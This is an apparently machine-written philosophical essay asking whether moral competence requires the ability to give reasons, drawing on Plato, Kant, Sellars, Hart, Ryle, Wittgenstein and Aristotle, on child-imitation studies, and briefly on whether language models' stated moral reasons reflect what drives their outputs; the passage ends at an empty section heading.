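# Whether moral competence requires the ability to give reasons for one's conduct

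## What the question asks

Moral competence is the lasting capacity that makes a person likely to act well. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that capacity includes, and one old dispute is whether it includes the ability to give reasons for one's conduct. Many people act well but cannot say why. Some philosophers hold that such people lack something a competent moral agent has, while others think they lack only the ability to put their reasons into words. The dispute has recently spread to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These programs produce moral reasons on request, but researchers disagree about whether those reasons govern what the programs do.

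Suppose Marta and Tom each find a wallet on a bus and take it, with the cash still in it, to the address on the card inside. A friend asks them why. Marta says that the owner will need it. Tom says, "That's what you do." When the friend presses him, he tries to say more but can't.

### The terms

Tom and Marta are equal in moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable conduct or output, whatever the cause. Returning a wallet counts the same whether the finder was kind or only afraid of the camera on the bus. Moral competence concerns what causes the conduct, and one returned wallet is weak evidence of that. We can't tell from it what Tom would do if the wallet belonged to a man who once cheated him, or if he found it in a town where everybody keeps what they find, so that "that's what you do" is no longer true of returning it.

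Such further cases are the main reason to care about competence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, describes proof of competence as "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", in a passage that UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham) quotes. The paper defines a model's competence as producing morally appropriate outputs based on morally relevant considerations. That definition already implies a position on whether competence requires giving reasons, since outputs must be based on the right considerations but no one has to state them.

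The word "reason" also has two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration that moved the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. But if she is moved instead by the benefit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company, she has done something there was good reason to do, but for a different reason.

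The owner's need for the wallet is a reason for both Marta and Tom to return it, whether or not Tom thinks of it. If we take Marta at her word, she acted for that reason. Tom's case is less clear. He may have acted on the existence of a convention, which is a reason of a sort, since people rely on conventions. If he acted from habit alone, he resembles a man in an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn. The man turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, sees nothing to be said for doing so, and seems not to be acting for a reason at all. Or the owner's need may have guided Tom although he cannot put it into words. His answer fits all three explanations, and people who disagree about him have often just assumed different ones.

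Articulacy is the ability to say what one's reasons are, which differs from the ability to justify one's conduct. A justification offers reasons to show that an action was right, and it need not mention what caused the action. Tom might explain why he returned a wallet by recalling that, when he was six, his mother made him take a stolen toy back to a shop. That could be the full causal explanation, but it wouldn't show that returning wallets is right. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has a similar case in Galahad, who is doing something pointless in pursuit of indefensible ends. His beliefs and desires explain what he is doing, but nothing justifies it. Justification is also possible without articulacy, as when a barrister justifies what her client did by citing facts the client never thought of.

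When Marta answers, "The owner will need it," she both reports what moved her and justifies the act, which is why the two are so easy to confuse. She could be sincerely wrong about what moved her, but the justification holds whatever went on in her mind.

### What "requires" might mean

Someone who holds that moral competence requires giving reasons may be making a constitutive claim, that giving reasons is part of competence. Tom is then not morally competent, however many wallets he returns. Or the claim may be evidential, that giving reasons is our best evidence of competence but not part of it, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever but not part of the fever. Or it may be developmental, that practice in giving reasons builds competence, which can last after the practice stops.

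Different things would refute each of these claims. The constitutive claim would be false if someone could not give reasons and we would still, on reflection, call them fully competent. The evidential claim can be tested partly by checking records of whether people who give good reasons go on to act better than people who don't, and whether their words predict this better than their past conduct does. Past conduct matters here because the claim is that reasons are the "best" evidence, and a neighbour who has watched Tom for twenty years has better evidence about him than any explanation could supply. The developmental claim calls for an experiment comparing a group that practises giving reasons with one that doesn't.

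One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A father asks his son after every quarrel why the other boy was upset, because he thinks such talk trains his son to notice people. He can also believe that a grown man who has forgotten how to talk that way is no worse for it. A care home asks applicants what they would do for a confused resident, and why, because it cannot observe each of them at work for a year before hiring. If it could, it might drop the question. And a philosopher who thinks argument mainly teaches people to argue might doubt that practice in giving reasons does much good, but still hold that competence includes having reasons to give.

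The constitutive claim only partly supports the evidential claim. If competence includes the ability to give reasons, then a person who lacks the ability lacks competence, but a person who has it may still not be competent. The more easily people can learn to give good reasons without being competent, the weaker the evidence that giving them provides. In an invented population of a hundred people, fifty are competent. All fifty can give good reasons, and so can forty-five of the others, who have picked them up from other people's talk. Hearing a good reason then raises the probability that the speaker is competent from 50% to about 53% (fifty in ninety-five).

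### What "able" might mean

"Able to give reasons" can likewise be read more or less strictly. On the least demanding reading, a person only has to recognise the reason when somebody else offers it. The friend says to Tom, "because the owner will need it, surely?" and Tom agrees. For this to count, Tom must also reject bad suggestions, such as that the owner might be grateful and rich, because someone who agrees with every suggestion isn't recognising the reason.

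Stating the reason unaided takes more skill, and Marta can do it. Defending it against objections takes more still. Her friend points out that the owner lives in a large house and won't miss the money, or that Marta herself once kept a banknote she found in the street, and asks what the difference is. Marta may well struggle to answer, since many decent people can't see such a difference on the spot, under pressure, even though some scoundrels can. The difference is that nobody could have traced the banknote's owner.

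Each of the three claims can take any of these strengths, which makes nine theses, some much more plausible than others. A modest thesis is that competence includes recognising the reason when someone offers it, and Tom may meet that standard. A severe one is that competence includes defending one's reasons against a clever opponent, which would disqualify a large part of humanity. A reasonable person might include recognition in the definition of competence, treat unaided statement as useful evidence, and value defence mainly as training. An argument for the modest thesis is not enough to establish the severe one.

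### Plato and Kant

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that true opinion guides action just as well as knowledge does. A man who has never travelled the road to Larisa, but has a true opinion about which road it is, will lead others there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always succeed, while the man with true opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will always succeed as long as his opinion is true. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge above true opinion. Socrates answers that a man may not keep a true opinion for long. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor, which run away unless someone ties them down. A man ties down a true opinion by working out why it is true, and it then becomes knowledge.

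In the wallet example, this means Tom is as good as Marta today but will be less dependable next year if someone tells him confidently enough that finders are keepers. It is less clear whether Plato requires a person to state the reason aloud. For what ties opinions down, the translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for an MIT philosophy class, uses the phrase "(giving) an account of the reason why", with "giving" in brackets. An older English version has "causal reasoning", which a person can do silently.

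Socrates then mentions a second disadvantage. He suggests that Themistocles and the other admired statesmen of Athens governed by right opinion, which is why they could not make other people like themselves. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things but know nothing of what they say. So a person who lacks the reason for his good judgment may lose that judgment and cannot pass it on, though neither problem makes his conduct worse while he has it.

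In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant considers the motive of good conduct rather than its stability. His example is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even inexperienced customers such as children, because it is good for business. Kant concludes that the man acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty has no moral worth. Moral worth here means the credit an agent earns for a right action, as distinct from the action's being right. Velleman compares this merchant with a shopkeeper who would prefer to short-change people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both men give the right change, but on Kant's view only the second man's act has moral worth.

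Kant also argues that conformity to the moral law is unreliable without the right ground. He calls it "only contingent and precarious" because a ground that is not moral will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. For example, a merchant who is honest for profit can't be relied on to treat a stranger honestly when cheating is safe.

This example gives less support than it might seem to for the view that moral competence requires the ability to give reasons. The merchant knows exactly why he charges fair prices and could tell anyone who asked, but his reason is not a good one. Kant himself thought ordinary people well equipped without theory. In his view, they do not think of the moral principle in its abstract, universal form, but they always judge by it, and one need only make them aware of it, as Socrates did, without teaching them anything new. That is close to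 recognition, the least demanding of the abilities above. Kant even remarks that irrelevant considerations easily confuse a philosopher's judgment. But he also warns that morals remain open to all sorts of corruption while people lack a clear grasp of their highest principle, which is the same worry Plato raises with the statues.

### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns from examples, not from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units to improve its performance. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* divides the training into three phases. First, the model learns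 to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it written by people. Developers then train it on a smaller, selected set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions or answering questions. Finally, human raters compare and score its outputs, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Some of this feedback now comes from machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Claude to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

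Human writing includes many accounts of people returning wallets and many explanations of why one should. A model trained to predict such text will produce "the owner will need it" as readily as Marta does, and raters will probably like the answer. The advice and the reason for it therefore come from the same training, so someone who hears both may fairly ask whether the model only learned to copy. Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes 2022 work in which Albrecht and colleagues found that language models scored at a "superhuman" level on ethics datasets, then reversed the models' verdicts by rewording the cases without changing their moral content. Those were early models, and the result may not hold for later ones. Learning from examples also does not prove that a model is only copying, since Tom and Marta learned from examples too.

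Developers already act on some of the claims about reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, explains most of its rules instead of just listing them. One reason it gives is that judgment combined with a few well-understood rules tends to carry over better to situations unlike those in training than "rules or decision procedures imposed as unexplained constraints". This resembles the developmental claim, except that the model receives reasons before it gives any. Anthropic presents it as its current understanding and offers no data for it in the document. The company also wants the reasoning a model displays to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, and the evidential claim depends on that match. A system trained on so much human discussion of right and wrong can give a good reason for returning a wallet whether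 or not the owner's need affects what it does.

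## Norms learned by imitation and norms held for reasons

Tom and Marta both learned from examples, so the difference between copying a norm and holding it for a reason can't be where the norm came from. Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers gave accounts of that difference, mostly in work on language, law or education.

### Three ways to fit a rule

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argues that a child cannot learn a first language by learning to obey its rules. The child can obey a rule only if he understands it, and he can understand it only in a language he already knows. He would have had to learn the rules of that language in yet another language, and so on, so he could never begin.

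One way out is to say that the child's noises merely conform to the rules. Sellars thought this conceded too much, since a cat that walks across a keyboard might type an English word and so conform to the rules of spelling by accident. He placed pattern-governed behaviour between conforming to rules and obeying them. One of his models was the dance by which a bee directs other bees to nectar. Each turn in the dance fits a pattern because natural selection favoured bees whose turns fitted it. The pattern therefore helps to explain the turn, even though bees do not think about the pattern.

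A lost wallet can be returned in all three ways. A man who mistakes a postbox for a litter bin and drops a wallet in it conforms to the norm when the post office sends the wallet home. A boy who hands back whatever he finds because his parents smiled when he did and frowned when he didn't is showing pattern-governed behaviour. A woman who tells herself that finders must return things, and returns the wallet in order to comply, is obeying a rule, though even she may not know what the rule is for.

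Sellars gives the boy's parents a larger role in his later work. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes trainers who reinforce behaviour that fits a pattern and extinguish behaviour that doesn't. They reason that because trainees ought to behave in a certain way, they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, explains these two kinds of ought with terms Sellars used in 1969. An ought-to-be is a "rule of criticism", a standard for judging how things are, while an ought-to-do is a "rule of action", addressed to someone who can follow it. One of Sellars's examples of an ought-to-be is that people ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved. Nobody can simply decide to feel sorrow, but parents can bring up a child so that he will.

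There is usually a good reason why a three-year-old says thank you, but the reason is his mother's, and he meets the standard because she acted on it.

Sellars thinks a child who begins by conforming to rules he doesn't grasp later takes over the mother's role, becoming able to criticise and train others and himself, and to propose new standards. The learner gropes his way forward on every level of language at once, from talk about the world to talk about talk, so Sellars warns against picturing the levels as a layer cake. If moral learning is similar, a toddler may already tell his brother to apologise while he is still learning to apologise himself.

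Reasoning from the facts also differs from reasoning about the rules, which Sellars illustrates with two speakers. Jones says that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith says that he is entitled to state the first claim and that this entitles him to state the second, which he then does. Both state the same two claims, but only Jones infers one from the other. Marta resembles Jones, since she reasons directly from the owner's need to returning the wallet. The woman who returns the wallet in order to comply with a rule is more like Smith.

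Must the learner know the reason for a norm himself, or is it enough that somebody else knows it? O'Shea reports a disagreement on a related question, what it takes to know by looking that an apple is red. Sellars required the speaker to have some implicit knowledge that she is reliable about such things. Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars, allows another person to vouch for her. By analogy, Tom's mother knows why wallets should be returned, and on a view like Brandom's that might be enough. But colour vision is easier to vouch for than a sense of what one owes to strangers, because we can test it on any number of apples.

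### A habit and a rule

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asks what a group would have to add to a shared habit before it had a rule. He is arguing against the theory that law rests on a people's habit of obeying a sovereign. He compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with one in which men bare their heads on entering a church. In both, most people do the same thing most of the time. Nobody need mind if a neighbour misses the cinema, but a man who keeps his hat on in church is criticised. People generally regard that criticism as justified, and so does the man himself unless he is a hardened offender. A group can also have a habit without any member knowing that the others share it, whereas a rule exists only if at least some members see the behaviour as a standard for everyone.

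Hart uses chess to illustrate what he calls the internal aspect of rules. An outside observer who recorded only that players all move the queen in the same way would miss that each player also has views about how everybody should move it. Players show these views when they object to a wrong move or admit to one of their own. People express this "critical reflective attitude" through criticism, demands and admissions, typically using words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart insists that the attitude is not a feeling, because someone can accept a rule without any sense of compulsion.

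A person with this attitude must be able to say, or at least signal, that somebody did wrong, which is more speech than Sellars requires of a trainee. But the attitude doesn't include a reason for the rule. A chess player asked why the queen moves as she does may have nothing to say except that those are the rules, and this doesn't make him a worse player. Tom's "That's what you do" could be an answer of this kind. He would then have more than a habit, because he would think badly of a finder who kept the money. Unlike Marta, though, he could fault the finder only for breaking the rule.

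Whether that is enough depends on how much morality resembles chess. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, pointed out that a vegetarian may say people must not kill animals for food while knowing that her society has no such rule. Her standard must therefore rest on something other than a shared practice. In a postscript published after his death, Hart accepted that his account fits only conventional rules, which people follow partly because others do. The rule for moving the queen is entirely conventional, and baring one's head in church is nearly so. Returning a lost wallet is at most partly conventional, since the owner would need the money even in a town where everybody keeps what they find.

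### Morality as a native language

Michael Oakeshott, an English political philosopher, thought that looking for such support could do more harm than good. In *The Tower of Babel* (1948) he describes two forms of moral life. In one, morality is "a habit of affection and behaviour". People act in ordinary situations as their upbringing has disposed them to, without applying a rule or consulting an ideal. They acquire the habit as they do their native language, by living with people who already have it. Somebody could write down much of what they learn as rules, as a grammarian does for a language, but they don't learn it from the rules. In the other form, people settle on ideals or rules, work out what these require in each case, and defend them against critics. This takes a different education, since people have to learn to state the ideals as well as apply them.

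Oakeshott complained that the constant self-examination in the reflective form of morality makes people both hesitant and fanatical. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes*, quotes his claim that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession" and his observation that people eager for justice come to forget charity. Laursen calls such claims remarkable, and they are sweeping. Oakeshott also thought that habits of conduct change gradually, as a language does, while a system of ideals resists change until it collapses. Plato had said that reasons tie good opinions down, but Oakeshott thought nearly the reverse, that a person's habits may hold when his arguments have failed him. Still, he preferred a mixture dominated by habit to habit alone, because a morality without reflection can sink into superstition.

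Peter Winch objected in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that Oakeshott wrote as if people either apply a rule consciously or act from habit. For Winch, a person is applying a criterion if it makes sense to distinguish a right from a wrong way of doing what he is doing, even if he can't formulate the criterion. When a teacher writes out the first few natural numbers and asks a pupil to continue, a pupil who keeps writing those same few figures has copied the teacher faithfully but learned nothing. He has to write figures the teacher never wrote, and they have to count as going on in the same way. So learning from examples involves knowing what would count as a mistake. Winch contrasts the pupil with a dog whose master has conditioned it to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until he gives the word. We say that the dog got the trick wrong only by analogy with people.

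Winch then applies this to morals, arguing that a person understands what it is to act honestly only as far as he understands what it is not to act honestly. Tom could easily meet that standard. He'd know that keeping the cash and returning the rest was wrong, even if he had never seen anyone do it. But he might still have no idea why the line between right and wrong falls where it does. Similarly, native speakers often hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say which rule it breaks. Winch's argument suggests that Oakeshott's habits involve more intelligence than the word "habit" implies, which Oakeshott might have accepted.

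### Why reasons cannot go all the way down

Winch's pupil comes from Wittgenstein, who together with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle supplied the best-known arguments against demanding reasons everywhere. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because an act of thinking about some rule or maxim accompanies and steers it. Step by step, his main argument is this:

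1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before the agent can consider the rule intelligently, he must consider another rule, about how to consider rules, and before that another.
4. Nobody can complete such a series, but people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

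Ryle compares this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the argument with instruction manuals. If every skilled performance needed instructions, applying those instructions would need further instructions, because applying them is also a skill.

Ryle has another regress argument, about the gap between thought and action. Even if the right maxim is already in the agent's mind, something still has to get him from the maxim to the deed. If we postulate a go-between that both understands maxims and moves the agent to act, the same gap opens inside the go-between, which then needs a go-between of its own. In Ryle's chess example, a clever player teaches a stupid one every maxim he knows. The stupid player can recite them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how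 to apply it. A tactless person can likewise know the rules of tact without seeing how to apply them.

These arguments show that some intelligent conduct needs no prior thought about rules, and that memorised principles are never enough to produce it. Ryle meant this to cover manners and morals as well as chess, and later writers who treat virtue as a skill have followed him. One of his examples of know-how is knowing how to behave at funerals. He also rejects the suggestion that an ordinary virtuous person must know the rules of right conduct "implicitly", because a fool could know them that way too and still act foolishly.

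But the arguments concern what must happen before or during the action, so they don't rule out requiring the agent to be able to give a reason afterwards, if asked. Ryle says it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions, but he doesn't say who must be able to state them.

Critics have also questioned whether using knowledge requires considering it. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone who opens a door acts on his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open it, without formulating this to himself. If so, an intelligent agent could be guided by truths he knows without starting Ryle's regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle on the grounds that by "knowing that" he meant, in this argument, considering maxims or instructions in order to guide one's action. This saves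 the argument but limits it to knowledge that the agent considers, and Tom may know that the owner needs the wallet without ever having told himself so.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argues that justifications for how we follow a rule come to an end. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two, but who writes 1004, 1008, 1012 after reaching 1000. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. The teacher can cite the rule, but the pupil may have understood "add two" to mean "add two up to 1000, and four after that". If the teacher offers another rule for interpreting the first, the pupil can misread that too. If every rule needed an interpretation, no rule could guide anybody. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and it shows in what people do when they follow the rule or go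 against it. Wittgenstein writes that somebody who has run out of justifications has reached bedrock and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

That sounds very like Tom, but Wittgenstein's speaker says it after exhausting his justifications, while Tom said it at the first question. The argument proves that nobody can have a further justification for every step, so a standard of competence that demanded one would disqualify everybody. Marta will also have little to add if her friend asks why the owner's need matters, and it would be strange to think less of her for it. But the argument leaves open how soon a competent person may stop, so someone who thinks that moral competence requires one good reason, or three, can accept all of it. It also doesn't show that every stopping place is equally good, since people have said "this is simply what we do" about binding their daughters'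 feet.

### From the that to the because

If justification ends in ways of acting that people learned without reasons, it matters how they might get from those to the reasons. Aristotle discusses this in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing "the that", the fact that an action is just or noble, from "the because", the explanation of why it is. He says that students of ethics need a good upbringing because it supplies "the that", which is where they have to start. Myles Burnyeat built an influential interpretation on this remark in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980).

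On Burnyeat's reading, learning "the that" is more than learning a list of approved actions. A child who does just things under guidance comes to enjoy them, and through that enjoyment he finds out for himself that they are worth doing, which he could not have learned by being told. Shame helps too, because a boy who is ashamed of a mean trick already sees it as mean and isn't only afraid of a slap. Arguments come later and work only on people with this background. They explain something the learner already knows and cares about.

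Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just things, since doing them seems to require being just already. He answers by comparing justice to grammar. A person may produce something grammatical by chance or at someone's prompting, but he is a grammarian only when he does it from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a just person acts knowingly, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. Aristotle doesn't list the ability to explain oneself among these conditions. On Burnyeat's reading, he does think full virtue includes understanding why an act is right ("the because"), but a person can have that understanding and still explain it poorly. Aristotle also advises people to listen to the unproved sayings of the old and experienced, because experience has given them an eye for what is right.

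In *Reason and Habit: The Paradox of Moral Education* (1963), the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters starts from the aim of producing people who conduct themselves rationally and intelligently. In their most formative years, children can't yet follow the reasons, so adults have to train them in habits, and this training may stunt the capacity for rational conduct that it should prepare for. Peters concludes that children can and must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He points out that a habit need not be mechanical, since someone in the habit of telling the truth may do so with great intelligence. The habits to avoid are the rigid ones that leave no room for later thought.

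This removes the apparent contradiction but not the practical problem. We need evidence about which kinds of training leave a child able to question what he has learned, and experiments on copying may provide some. If Sellars is right about the layer cake, Peters's problem may be milder than it looks, because children will have begun to ask questions and criticise long before their training is finished.

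### A test on one norm

Saying thank you is a good test of these distinctions because parents drill it so early. The main reason to say it is that somebody has taken trouble for one's sake, and thanks show that one has noticed. Two women, Ines and Ruth, might each say thank you a dozen times a day. Ines says it when somebody hands her something, copying what she saw as a child, while Ruth is responding to the trouble people take. On most days nobody could tell them apart, and asking them why they say it might not help, since both might answer that it's only polite.

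People who learned a norm by imitation and people who hold it for reasons behave differently in new cases. Suppose Ines has learned by imitation to say thank you when someone hands her something, while Ruth understands why people thank each other. If a colleague quietly corrects a mistake in Ines's accounts before a meeting, or a neighbour spends an evening looking for her cat without finding it, Ines says nothing, because nobody has handed her anything. Ruth would thank them both, although nobody ever taught her to do so in such cases. Ines also thanks a man who hands her a court summons as warmly as she thanks the postman. If Ines did thank the neighbour, that would be weak evidence that she understood the reason, because she would also do it if she had often heard people thank each other for searching. A tester would then need a case less like anything she has heard.

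Ines and Ruth also differ in how they criticise other people. If thanking is only a habit for Ines, in Hart's sense, she won't criticise anyone for leaving it out. If she treats it as a rule, she will tell off her nephew for not saying "thank you", even though he hugs her when he opens her present and wears the scarf all through supper. She will be satisfied with her niece, who says the words in a tone that embarrasses everyone. Ruth would judge the children the other way round, and she would excuse a guest whose family doesn't thank close relatives because it sounds cold. Criticising others therefore doesn't by itself show that someone holds a norm for its reason. We have to look at what she objects to and which excuses she accepts, and she can object without stating a reason, for example by frowning at the niece.

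The last difference appears when the reason for a norm does not apply. Ruth thanks her brother-in-law for a bottle of wine, then finds out that he took it from her own cellar. He went to no trouble for her, so she feels that he got the thanks under false pretences. Ines, in the same position, sees nothing wrong, because he handed her a bottle and she said thank you. This test also needs some care, because people who hold a norm for a reason usually have the habit as well, and can act on it even when the reason is absent. Ruth sometimes thanks a cash machine, for example, but when she notices, she recognises that the thanks was misplaced.

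## How young children pick up norms by copying

Psychologists have run similar tests on children who are too young to explain much. They give a child something to copy, then watch what he does when he is alone, what he objects to in other people, and when he refuses to copy. Most of the children are between one and five years old.

### Eager imitators

Forman, Aksan and Kochanska (2004), in *Toddlers' Responsive Imitation Predicts Preschool-Age Conscience*, tested whether children who imitate their mothers more as toddlers later show more conscience. At 14 and 22 months, the children watched their mothers perform actions for them to imitate, and the researchers recorded how accurately each child copied the actions and how motivated the child was. At 33 and 45 months, they observed the children's guilt and how far they followed rules of their own accord. Children who had imitated more as toddlers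 did show more conscience, and motivation and accuracy each improved the prediction separately.

Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe how their laboratory measures "conscience". The researchers watch how upset a child gets after damaging something or hurting somebody, and whether he leaves forbidden objects alone, keeps at a dull chore and sticks to the rules of a game when no adult is looking. They also count a growing understanding of rules as part of conscience, but their article leaves it out, partly because it develops later. A child with a high score therefore behaves well and gets upset when he doesn't, but he may not know why the objects are forbidden.

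Toddlers who imitate keenly are more likely than others to be conscientious at four, but this correlation doesn't establish that imitation made them so. Although the researchers measured imitation first, Kochanska and Aksan also report that children differ reliably before their second birthday in how distressed they are after doing wrong and how well they respect prohibitions. Some of the children's conscience may therefore have already been present when their mothers were demonstrating.

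Imitation and conscience could also have a common cause. Forman and Kochanska (2001), in *Viewing Imitation as Child Responsiveness*, watched 106 children at 14 and 22 months and found that those who readily copied their mothers' pretend play also tended to respond well to their mothers' discipline. They proposed that both behaviors come from a single willingness to go along with a parent. Imitation might then be an early sign of conscience without contributing to it. Temperament and upbringing may matter as well. Kochanska and Aksan expect fearful children to feel guilt more readily and children with good impulse control to behave better, and they cite evidence that gentle discipline makes children more cooperative. To find out whether imitation itself contributes to conscience, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of toddlers several months of extra imitation games and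 compare the two halves at age four.

### Copying actions that do nothing

A correlation also gives little information about what a child thinks he is doing when he copies. Psychologists have learned more from overimitation, the copying of actions that are visibly unnecessary for the goal. Horner and Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who were getting a reward out of a transparent box. Children will copy a tap on the lid even when they can see that it does nothing, whereas chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave such steps out.

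Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from copying useless steps. They began with 63 children aged three to five. An experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of each of eight transparent containers, adding useless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children had to say which steps he needed and which were "silly", and he praised them lavishly when they were right. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar see-through object, again with useless steps. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

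The training seemed to make little difference. The researchers compared these children with 62 others who had to get the turtle out without a demonstration. The odds that a child would operate the useless mechanism were 147 times as high after a demonstration for one object, 22 times for another and five times for the third. Children who had been best at spotting silly steps in training copied the useless steps as often as the others did.

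The children may have copied because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. To test this, he told them that the study was over and gave them a prize. Then he pretended to remember that his assistant might have forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to look while he hurried to get ready for somebody else. Copying fell significantly for only one of the three objects, and the children still worked that object's useless mechanism four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration. The researchers warned another 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and firmly told them not to copy it, but this made no detectable difference.

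Lyons and colleagues concluded that the children were mistaken about how the objects worked. When an adult deliberately does something to an unfamiliar object, a child automatically assumes the action is necessary. This is usually a good way to learn about light switches and tin openers, whose workings he can't see, but it misleads him when the adult adds a useless step. The children did care about efficiency. When the experimenter turned a wire basket by an awkward handle, 78% of those who copied the useless turn found an easier way to do it.

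If that is the whole explanation, overimitation has little to do with norms. The child turns the basket because he thinks he won't get the turtle otherwise, not because he thinks people ought to turn it. But adults overimitate too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo, and an accomplice posing as a visitor opened it using some useless steps. Most of the children who saw this, and even most of the adults, then copied every useless step without knowing they were in an experiment. Most of those adults probably didn't think the useless steps were needed to open the box, though some may have copied the whole routine because that was quicker than thinking about it.

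### Protest at a puppet

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, distinguish three reasons a child might copy an adult who taps a box before opening it. The child may think the tap helps to open the box, which is the explanation Lyons and colleagues give. He may want to be like the adult, or to please her. Or he may think tapping is part of the activity, as kicking the ball is part of football even though carrying it into the goal would be more reliable.

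Wanting to be like someone is a plausible reason for children to copy them, because even infants take imitation as a sign of a bond. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas (2024) showed 12-month-olds a film of a person between two puppets. One puppet repeated her nonsense words, and the other answered with different ones. When the person then became distressed, 22 of 32 infants looked first at the puppet that had imitated her. The researchers take this to mean that the infants expected that puppet to respond.

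All of these explanations predict that a child will copy the adult, so Keupp and colleagues looked at what he does when somebody else leaves out the tap. If a puppet opens the box without tapping, a child who believed the tap was necessary learns that it isn't and has no reason to object. A child who tapped to be like the adult has no reason to object either, since it needn't matter to him whether the puppet is like her too. But a child who thinks tapping is part of the activity will think the puppet has done it wrong, even though the box opened. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) later put it, he will assume that everyone ought to conform, not only himself and the adult he copied.

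In the 2013 experiment, 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds each played three games. First, the puppet made some obvious mistakes, such as trying to fit a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, so that the children would get used to correcting it. An adult then demonstrated each game twice, performing a useless action on a separate piece of equipment and then an action that produced an effect, such as ringing a bell. She introduced the demonstrations in one of two ways. For some children she emphasised the goal by talking about ringing the bells. For others she first showed that the apparatus could ring, then said she would show them what else one could do, and called the whole performance by a made-up name, "daxing". After the child had had a turn, the puppet played once with the useless action and once without it. The researchers recorded any spontaneous protest, and after each of the puppet's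 turns the adult asked the child whether it had played correctly.

Children often copied the useless action, whichever introduction they had heard. They protested only when the puppet left the action out, and more often if the adult had presented the game as daxing. In that condition they also said, when asked, that leaving it out was a mistake. An earlier paper, *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (Kenward, 2012), similarly reported that preschoolers criticised someone else for failing to copy unnecessary actions.

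The children objected only when the puppet skipped the useless action, and they objected more when they had learned a name for the game. Neither pattern is explained by the suggestion that the warm-up had taught them to find fault with the puppet. But the name affects what the protest means, because a child may think only that anyone who skips a step hasn't daxed. That is a real standard, and the child applies it to others, but it falls short of thinking that the puppet has behaved badly.

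The adult in these games also made it plain that she was showing the child something. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds sometimes need no such hint. The children saw an adult do something once, with no sign in her words or behaviour that it was the proper thing to do, yet they inferred a norm and objected when others broke it. The researchers call this tendency "promiscuous normativity". It makes children quick learners of local custom, but it must also leave them with some norms that nobody else holds, such as a rule that the left boot always goes on first, picked up from watching a grandparent.

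### Whom children copy

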